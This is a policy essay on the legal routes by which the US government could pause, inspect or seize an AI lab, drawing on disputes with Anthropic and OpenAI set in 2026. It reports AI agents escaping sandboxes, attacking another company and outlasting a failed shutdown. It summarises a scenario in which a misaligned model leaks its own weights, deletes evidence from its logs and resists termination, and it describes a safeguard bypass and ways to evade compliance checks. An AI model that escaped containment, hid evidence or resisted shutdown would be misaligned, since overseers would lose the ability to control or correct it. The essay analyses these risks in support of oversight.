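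### Emergency powers and the foreign link

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare a national emergency to activate powers in other statutes, and must name the ones in use. The declaration does not by itself give the president any power over a lab. It can take effect the same day, but the president must publish it, so this route is unsuitable for a response that has to stay secret.

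The most important of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. It lets the president investigate, block or prohibit transactions and freeze property, but only to address a threat that comes wholly or in large part from outside the United States. The property or transaction must also involve a foreign interest.

If foreign spies had copied a lab's model weights, the president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze the assets of the people responsible and ban American companies from renting them chips. If the danger came from a model improving itself in an American data center, the foreign link that IEEPA requires would be much harder to show. Officials might point to a rival state's interest in stealing the model, or to the lab's foreign investors, such as OpenAI's Japanese backer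 SoftBank.

That second argument has some precedent. In 2002 an appeals court let the government freeze the property of an Illinois charity because foreigners had a beneficial interest in it. But the government had accused the charity of links to terrorism, and a judge may not accept that an American lab's research counts as a foreign transaction because the lab has a minority investor in Tokyo. The Supreme Court has also struck down tariffs imposed under IEEPA, so judges would probably examine a new use of the law closely. IEEPA also exempts information and informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok.

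Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of certain electronic devices in a national emergency, without requiring a foreign connection. Bullock and colleagues note that these devices might include computers and servers, which would make it one of the few laws that could plausibly let a president switch off a data center. They also think a president is unlikely to use it. Congress wrote the provision for radio stations and for equipment that an enemy could use for navigation, and a court would have to read it very broadly to cover a cluster of AI chips.

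### Contracts and supply-chain designations

As a customer, the government can also make security rules, inspections or limits on internal use a condition of its contracts, and it doesn't need an emergency to do so. Companies with classified contracts already have to follow detailed security rules and admit inspectors. Over time, terms like these could amount to soft nationalization.

A lab that agrees to new terms can sign them in a day. Changing contracts across a whole department takes longer. In January 2026, for example, the Defense Department gave itself 180 days to put new wording into its AI contracts. The main weakness of using contracts is that the lab can refuse the new terms and give up the work. Most of a leading lab's money comes from private customers and investors, so losing federal contracts might cost it less than a pause would. A lab could also sue if the government used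 a contract to punish it for its opinions or to control matters unrelated to the work.

A harsher option is a supply-chain designation, which lets the Defense Department keep a company out of sensitive contracts on the ground that an adversary could sabotage or subvert its products. The department has already tried this against Anthropic. The designation affects what the government and its contractors buy, so a lab could keep improving its models without federal customers. The government would also lose its own access to the lab.

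The lab could argue that Congress was concerned with sabotage by adversaries, not with an American company that disagrees with officials. It could also point to any DPA order against it, since, as Rozenshtein observes, the government would struggle to explain why a company is both too risky to buy from and so essential that it must sell.

### The steel seizure case

When a president goes beyond a statute, courts turn to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared a shortage of weapons. Hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them, but on the government's behalf.

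The steel companies sued at once. A district judge ruled for them at the end of April, an appeals court put that ruling on hold, and on June 2 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found that no statute authorized Truman's seizure and that being commander in chief did not allow a president to take private property to keep factories running.

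Two laws, including the DPA, allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize factories in labor disputes and had decided against it.

Justice Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and later courts have relied on that opinion more than on Black's. It sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done:

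- **With Congress's authorization,** express or implied, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
- **Where Congress has been silent,** the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- **Against Congress's will,** express or implied, the president's power is at its lowest, and only a power that the Constitution gives to the president alone can save the action.

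Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group, because Congress had set out other ways to take property and Truman had ignored them.

A pause order could fall into any of the three categories. If a judge accepted that the DPA's allocation power covered it, the president would be acting with authorization. If the judge rejected that reading, the order would probably land in the twilight zone, since Congress has not decided whether a president may halt AI research. There, a ten-day order backed by evidence from several independent experts would have a better chance than an indefinite one based on a single lab's figures. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a president's suspension of private claims against Iran partly because Congress had long gone along with similar measures, but there is no such history for AI.

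Congress could also move a pause order into the weakest group by passing a law that doesn't mention AI. The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill that a committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would let presidents use Title I only after declaring a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. If it became law, a president who skipped the declaration to keep a pause secret would be defying a limit Congress had just set.

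Seizing a lab would be much harder to defend. The DPA's power to requisition property, which Truman had not used properly, lapsed in 1953, and Congress has not restored it. A court could easily conclude that Congress decided presidents should not have it. The other law from Truman's time, the Selective Service Act, still lets a president take over a plant that refuses military orders for goods Congress has authorized for the armed forces, but a lab could avoid seizure by accepting the orders. An owner could also demand compensation for whatever the government took.

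The government held the steel mills for most of the 55 days between the seizure and the final ruling. At an AI research multiplier of 10, a lab would make about 18 months of algorithmic progress in 55 days. A president could therefore delay an intelligence explosion long enough to matter even if the order was eventually struck down, provided that judges left it in place while they heard the case. For the same reason, a president with bad motives could do a lot of damage before losing in court.

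The threat of an order may be enough to make a lab comply. Baker notes that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation because a power might exist. A lab with a doubtful legal position, a frightened board and government officials on site might agree to a two-week pause before anyone settles whether the government could have ordered it.

### Building the powers in advance

Most of these difficulties come from applying old statutes to something legislators did not foresee. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should prepare before they know which rules they will need. Radical optionality means avoiding heavy regulation of AI for now while building strong institutions, good sources of information and flexible legal powers, so that officials could act quickly and with some competence if a serious danger appeared.

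Winter and Bullock argue that a government should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparing for AI, which could transform society within ten years in ways that are very uncertain. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology, so detailed rules written early are likely to be wrong. Yet hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence will start too late. Even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being wasted, they think the remaining 5 percent could easily justify it.

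The case for preparing is particularly strong for an intelligence explosion, where a government might have a few weeks to do what normally takes years. But it is easier to accept for experts and testing facilities, which only cost money if they go unused, than for emergency powers. A power to shut down a company would remain available to the next president even if it had never been used.

The DPA shows the risk. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a law for wartime mobilization has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to subsidize industries they favor. Republicans called President Biden's use of it to require AI reporting an overreach, but in February 2026 a Republican administration threatened to use it far more coercively against Anthropic. Declared emergencies also tend to last. The one President Carter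 declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force because every president since has renewed it.

A power to pause AI research would be especially tempting to misuse. A president could halt a lab that had criticized the administration and let a friendlier competitor catch up, or could threaten a pause to make a lab change how its model answers political questions. Because the evidence would be secret, outsiders might not be able to tell a real emergency from an invented one.

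Winter and Bullock treat harm to innovation as the only serious drawback of an emergency power. That seems too narrow, because a power that a president can easily abuse is also a serious danger. But even without such a law, a president can already threaten a lab with the Defense Production Act, export controls and the loss of its contracts, and those powers are vague, which makes the threats harder to challenge. A narrow statute could be safer than current law. It could require a finding by technical experts, end a pause after two or three weeks unless Congress extended it, send the evidence within days to a judge with a security clearance, and forbid any order about a model's political views.

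Until Congress passes something like that, a government would have to work with the following.

| Option | Strongest existing authority | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding records to check the claim | DPA section 705 | A lab that refuses can make the government go to court |
| Pause order | DPA allocation, or a priority contract that fills the lab's research chips | A judge may see it as a pretext for a ban that Congress never authorized |
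| Joint oversight committee | Contract terms that the lab accepts | The lab can give up the contract |
| Security takeover | Security rules for classified contracts | The rules cover classified work, not the whole company, unless the lab agrees to more |
| Nationalization | Selective Service Act, if the lab refuses a qualifying military order | The lab can accept the order, and *Youngstown* rules out a seizure without a statute behind it |
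| Acceleration | DPA priority contracts for chips and equipment | Taking over competitors' data centers would need the barely tested allocation power |

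## How Washington intervened at AI labs in 2026

The US government used or threatened several of these powers against AI labs in 2026. In February, the Defense Department gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the military's use of its models. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's two newest models. By early December, the National Security Agency had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Nobody suspected an intelligence explosion in these cases, but they are the best evidence so far of how quickly Washington can act against a lab and what goes wrong when it does.

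### The February ultimatum

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept contract terms allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

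On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. By February 26 the Pentagon seemed to be backing away from using the act, and it went ahead with the designation instead.

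Anthropic refused the same day. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude that day. Within a week, the Treasury had dropped Claude too, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons had told its teams to pause work that relied on it.

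The government could move this fast because it was a customer and needed nothing from Anthropic to stop using Claude. It justified the ban in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the ban, which argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. On March 4, the official who wrote the memo was still emailing Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. In court, the government largely abandoned the memo's argument. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on military systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

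Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and exceeded its authority under the first law. She also counted the government's unfulfilled threat to use the Defense Production Act against it, because the threat contradicted the claim that Anthropic was a danger.

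On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation under the second law, which dates from 2018. The wording of the two laws may help explain the split, since the first concerns sabotage by "an adversary" and the 2018 law covers "any person". The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. They added that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. They also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

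Neither case is over. Axios expected the government to appeal Judge Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, and Morse predicts that the court will agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

As with the steel seizure, the delay would matter more in a crisis than the final ruling. Judge Lin's decision came 181 days after the ban. At an AI research multiplier of 10, a lab would make about five years of algorithmic progress in that time. Courts can suspend a measure much sooner, but in April the D.C. Circuit declined to do so. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed a contained financial harm to one company against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, and sided with the government. Judges might defer to the government at least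 as much if it had evidence of an intelligence explosion, although an order to stop research would hurt a lab far more than losing a customer.

The 2018 law also has an urgent procedure that lets an agency head act first and hear the company's objections afterward. That would suit an emergency, but a designation still could not stop a lab's research.

The ultimatum also hurt the government, which had wanted fewer limits on Claude and ended up with many agencies without it at all. Less than six weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The NSA and NASA were soon deploying it, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites. A government may urgently need a lab's cooperation, so it has good reason to avoid a public break with the lab over another issue.

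### The June export-control order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day.

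Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government said it was concerned that hostile users could do the same.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by shutting out everyone. American businesses that had built Fable into their software lost access along with foreign ones. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular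 frontier model.

Two weeks later, on June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that week that he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Commerce lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day.

Anthropic had to make commitments to get the controls lifted. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models as well. According to Noqta, Lutnick's letter also said the controls could be reimposed if "circumstances change" or Anthropic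 broke its commitments. The company also promised officials earlier access to important new models, and computing power and staff to help test them.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, so ordinary users are still affected. The order lasted 18 days, but it gave the government a continuing say in how Anthropic releases its models, without any new law.

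### Safeguard or retaliation

The order can be defended as a precaution. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, so only its safeguards made it safe for the public. When someone gets past those safeguards within days of a release, officials can't immediately know what else the method could unlock. They could restore access later, but they could not undo a cyberattack. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that on June 22 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI threats to well-defended systems were months away. The warning came after the order, but it suggests that the concern was widely shared.

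Anthropic's tests appear to weaken the technical case for the order. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The government was therefore denying foreigners a capability that a Chinese company already offered them, and it did not restrict the other models. The order also matched the danger poorly, because an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy. Export control law covers foreigners, so the choice of law seems to have determined who lost access.

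Just Security noted speculation that the government's real motive was to target Anthropic, given the February designation and the lack of similar action against other labs. The government never published the order, and Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials may have issued the order to punish that resistance, or simply because their requests had failed.

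OpenAI's experience fits the second explanation somewhat better. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. The government was evidently worried about more than one company, and it did not need to issue an order to OpenAI, which cooperated. Judge Lin's later finding of retaliation makes the darker explanation more believable, but that finding concerned a different decision, led by a different department.

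A suspension of a few days, while experts examined the bypass, seems reasonable. Eighteen days is hard to justify on the evidence now public, because running the same prompts through other models should not take long. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and officials may have had intelligence they didn't share. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

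### The cryptography request

In July, Anthropic was still publishing its code-breaking research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how an earlier version of Mythos had helped weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The model had also helped find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result threatened systems in use.

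More worrying results stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

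The administration asked the labs to pause cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* story of December 3, which said that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. No legal order behind the request is publicly known, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs complied.

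In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks. They also brought forward their own switch to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

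The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause. This sounds like a polite refusal, though they could have written the same thing if they had quietly agreed to stop some of the work.

The secret lasted for months and then came out within days. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two government notices issued on December 2. The NSA and two other federal bodies said in one that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" in the other. Rumors were already circulating that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report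 that the conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the labs coordinated their statements.

VandeHei considers the response smart and proactive. Its strengths were that the labs reported a dangerous discovery promptly and that the government could start warning people to upgrade their encryption before anyone was known to have exploited the flaws. But compliance was hard to check, because an AI system working on code-breaking can look much like one working on pure mathematics. The NSA would have needed access to the labs' internal records to know whether the work had stopped.

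### Comparing the three cases

| | February ultimatum | June order | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from decision to effect | Three days from ultimatum to ban, and some agencies dropped Claude the same day | Same day | Unknown; the request came weeks before the press reported it |
| Legal basis | Two procurement laws, after a threat to use the DPA | Probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | None publicly known |
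| Technical justification | A four-page memo, written after the ban | Amazon's report of a way around Fable's safeguards | The labs' own unpublished findings |
| Company's response | Anthropic refused, then sued | Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, then negotiated | The labs restricted access to the findings but announced no pause |
| Side effects | Agencies lost a tool they used, and the litigation continues | American customers lost access, and a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests | Conflicting warnings and nervous markets |
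| Internal research affected | None directly | Work by foreign staff using the two models | One line of research, to an unknown extent |

In the first two cases, the government acted within hours of deciding to, and the trouble came from thin evidence and carelessly defined scope. This suggests that speed would not be the main obstacle to an order in a crisis. Officials who had spent a week checking the claim inside the lab would have a much better record to show a judge than the Defense Department had in March.

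Stopping an intelligence explosion would be harder than anything the government tried in 2026. The June order cut off access to released products but didn't stop training. Millions of people could see that Anthropic had obeyed it, whereas the public couldn't see whether a lab had obeyed an order about internal use. The June order also put commercial pressure on Anthropic to settle, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed its best model back on the market. A lab ordered to stop internal research would have fewer angry customers, but it might fight the order harder if it thought a competitor was catching up.

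The December case is a closer parallel to an intelligence explosion, since it concerned unreleased models and internal research. But code-breaking is a sideline the labs could give up without much loss, while improving their models is their main business. A lab that agreed to a request about code-breaking might well refuse one about improving its models. The government would then have to issue an order and find a legal basis for it, which it did not have to do in December.

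Anthropic was involved in all three cases, and it had an unusually bad relationship with the administration for much of the year. Another lab might comply sooner or be treated more gently. The public record is probably also skewed toward interventions that went badly or leaked. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If those labs complied quietly, private pressure may work better than these three cases suggest.

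## Ordering the lab to pause

No government made a lab stop training in 2026, but OpenAI voluntarily stopped twice. In July, thousands of its agents broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment where the company tests unreleased models, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, reviewed its other work item by item to decide what could resume, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

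On September 20 another agent got around the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI announced a second pause five days later (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the restart to October 23, four weeks after the announcement.

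So a leading lab can stop much of its research for a month and keep its customers. But OpenAI chose what to stop, checked its own compliance and decided when to restart. A government would have to set these terms in writing, knowing that the lab might look for loopholes.

### What to stop

| Activity stopped | What slows down | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining runs | The next generation of models | AI-run research, and further training of existing models |
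| Reinforcement learning | Gains in reasoning, coding and other skills | The search for better algorithms |
| AI-run experiments | The testing of new ideas | Planning, theory and coding by AI, and experiments run by people |
| Internal use of the newest model | All research that relies on that model | Research by people and older models |
| All of these | Nearly all development | Service to customers, and thinking by human researchers |

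Stopping new training runs is the most obvious measure and probably the weakest, because the lab's AI researchers would keep finding better algorithms. The lab could then apply them all when the order ended.

Taking away the newest model does more, but the lab would fall back on the previous one. Suppose the newest model gives an AI research multiplier of 10 and the previous one gives 4. In a 14-day pause that covered only the newest model, the lab would still make eight weeks' worth of algorithmic progress. To slow the loop, officials would also have to stop the experiments, because even a very good researcher needs them to find out which ideas work.

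"Internal use" needs a careful definition, since a lab's staff also use AI for email, accounts and computer security. OpenAI's July rule is a good starting point because it depended on whether a model could run code or use online tools. Inspectors can check that much more easily than they can judge what an employee meant to do with an answer.

### A sample order

The draft below assumes a lab with a multiplier of about 10 and one positive finding from an assessment team. Its legal basis would be the allocation power in the Defense Production Act, which has the weaknesses already described. The numbers are judgments, and officials should adjust them to the lab.

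1. Scope: On receiving this order, the company shall stop all internal use of its newest model. If a second assessment team confirms the finding, the company shall also stop pretraining, reinforcement learning, and experiments that AI systems design or run. The order covers every subsidiary, contractor and rented data center. Customers may keep using released models.
2. Duration: The halt on the newest model ends after five days unless the second team has confirmed the finding. The full pause lasts 14 days. The president may renew it once, for another 14 days, after giving Congress the evidence.
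3. Compute limit: Permitted research may use no more than 2 percent of the chips that the company was using for research on the day before the order.
4. Preservation: The company shall not delete or alter any model weights, saved training states, logs or chip schedules. It shall keep the newest model's weights in encrypted storage, off every network, under two keys, one of which the inspectors hold.
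5. Permitted safety work: The company may test the newest model for misalignment and dangerous abilities, repair security flaws and improve monitoring. Inspectors must approve each project in advance. The company may not use the results to train a more capable model during the pause.
6. Inspection: Inspectors may enter any site at any hour, take their own readings of power and chip activity, and question staff in private.
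7. Restart: The company may resume one activity at a time, once inspectors confirm that monitoring covers it, that the shutdown system has worked in an unannounced drill, and that outside experts have tried to break the containment and failed.

The halt comes first because, on the odds worked out earlier, a single positive finding is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The compute limit is above zero because testing a model requires running it. Over 14 days, 2 percent of the research chips provides as much computing as the whole research fleet does in about seven hours. Monitoring would use some of that. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

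The limit applies to all research chips, whereas older rules were based on the size of a single training run. Epoch AI notes that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99 percent of training compute and was a reasonable guide to a model's abilities. Labs now get much of their progress from other methods, so a lab could obey a limit on large pretraining runs and still keep improving its models.

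### Checking compliance on site

Power use is the easiest thing to check, because inspectors can put their own meter on the supply, out of reach of the lab's models. Suppose a research site has 100,000 chips that each draw 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.2 kilowatts when idle. At full load they draw 100 megawatts. With 2,000 chips doing permitted work and the rest idle, they draw about 22 megawatts. If the lab secretly ran another 10,000 chips, the load would rise by 8 megawatts, which inspectors would easily notice. But running only 200 extra chips, enough for a lab to learn something useful, would raise the load by less than 1 percent, which inspectors could miss.

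Inspectors also can't use power readings to tell research from customer service when both share a site. Records of chip and network activity help, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly in a large pretraining run, which looks quite different from answering customers. Inspectors could also unplug the fast cables between groups of chips, which would cripple a big training run but do little harm to a chatbot.

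AI models doing research are much harder to spot, because a model writing code for the lab uses chips in the same way as one writing code for a customer. Reinforcement learning is also hard to spot, because the model spends much of the training producing answers, as it would for customers. Inspectors could compare how much text the chips generate with how much goes to customers' accounts. If much of it went to no customer, someone inside the lab was probably using it. The lab could invent customers, so inspectors would have to investigate the largest accounts.

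Job records list what each group of chips was doing, for whom and with what code. Inspectors could check a random sample against the chip and power data. If 100 of 10,000 jobs broke the order, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If only ten did, the chance would drop to about 26 percent. Both figures hold only if inspectors recognize a forbidden job when they see one. If the lab rents its data centers, the owner's records are a second source that the lab doesn't control.

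### How a lab could get around the order

The simplest way for a lab to evade the pause is to call the work safety research. Much safety research uses the same methods as ordinary development. OpenAI's August plan, for example, includes better reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A better grader can discourage deception and also produce a more capable model. Inspectors who have trained large models would catch the crude cases but disagree about others. The compute limit would restrict the damage from projects they misjudge.

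Research could also move elsewhere. The sample order covers rented data centers, and officials could send copies to the large cloud companies so that they refuse new work from the lab. But officials could not stop a researcher from resigning and joining a competitor, and a valuable algorithmic idea may fit on one page.

Pausing only the leading lab could let its competitors catch up. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the AI 2027 scenario, puts two other American labs only a month behind OpenBrain. A 14-day order against OpenBrain alone would let them close almost half of that gap, and one renewal would let them close nearly all of it. They would then reach the same dangerous point, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The government should therefore prepare orders for every lab that is close behind and serve them together. Labs might accept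 this more readily than an order aimed at one company. Axios found in September 2026 that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they were in a race that they couldn't safely slow on their own.

### A system that resists shutdown

All of these checks assume that the lab can switch its model off. In the AI Futures scenario, the model has prepared for the order. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, predicts that the company may discover it is misaligned. It uses its role in the company's computer security to let Chinese hackers steal its weights and to cover their tracks. It then removes the most damaging evidence from its own logs. The government has a competitor's AI model test Agent-4 for a week, but human scientists find the results ambiguous. By the time the president orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy, there are copies outside the company, and Agent-4 later spreads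 from China to data centers around the world.

The scenario assumes that a model this capable would resist being paused, and presents this as plausible without trying to prove it. The agents that escaped OpenAI's sandboxes did something far less ambitious, but they got past barriers the company had built to hold them, and the September escape came after the company had strengthened those barriers.

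Shutdown systems can also fail. In the September incident, monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In that time, each copy of a model that thought at 50 times human speed, like OpenBrain's in September 2027, would do 125 hours of thinking, or about three working weeks.

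Officials who suspect misalignment should carry out the halt before they announce it. They should plan it in person and on paper, because a model with access to the company's email could read about it. Technicians would disconnect the data center from outside networks by hand, cancel the model's passwords and access keys, copy the logs, stop the jobs and cut power to the chips. They would also need to search other data centers for copies. If copies were already outside the lab's control, a pause order would still stop the lab from building a successor, but intelligence agencies and cloud companies would have to find them.

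### Thresholds for stopping and restarting

An order to pause would be easier for a lab to accept and for a judge to uphold if the government had set the threshold for stopping in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets such thresholds for the company's own models. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability, the company must have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in hacking. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

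A government could adopt the same standard of proof and stop a lab when evaluators can't rule out a multiplier of 10 and the lab can't show that it can monitor its models. This standard would produce false alarms, so it should trigger only the five-day halt. The government should not copy how OpenAI makes the decision, because OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders reject their safety advisers' recommendations.

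The conditions for restarting are harder to define. In September, OpenAI said it would wait until it had confirmed that the hole in its network was closed and had made further attempts to break its own defenses. Those conditions suit a security flaw, but no comparable test exists for misalignment, and a model may behave well because it detects the test. In the AI Futures scenario, the government's experts conclude that a misaligned model could probably protect its goals from further training, so the lab would have to train a new one by different methods.

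The order could avoid this problem by letting the lab leave the suspect model in storage and resume from an earlier model that had raised no alarm. Nobody would then have to prove that the suspect model is safe. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it abandoned the training run behind the September escape and planned a new one with more alignment work, according to 北京商报. An earlier model might have the same flaw in a milder form, but it would be weaker and easier to monitor.

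### The proposal to limit perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

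Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the common measure. If pretraining loss is in natural-log units, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.47, which means that its prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about two and a half equally likely options.

The measure is attractive because labs already calculate it and because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR comment that the measure is much better than computing power alone, because much of the current acceleration comes from using chips more efficiently. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

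Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. The measure misses gains from reinforcement learning. A lab can shift the number by changing its mix of training data or the format of the test. And a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

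Kaplan's figures, given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), support the first objection well. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a worse loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Each lab also tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends between labs but not levels.

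Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading labs, which Ivanov doubts, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A lab progressing at 5.5 times the normal rate would still progress at nearly three times that rate. Labs would presumably also put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

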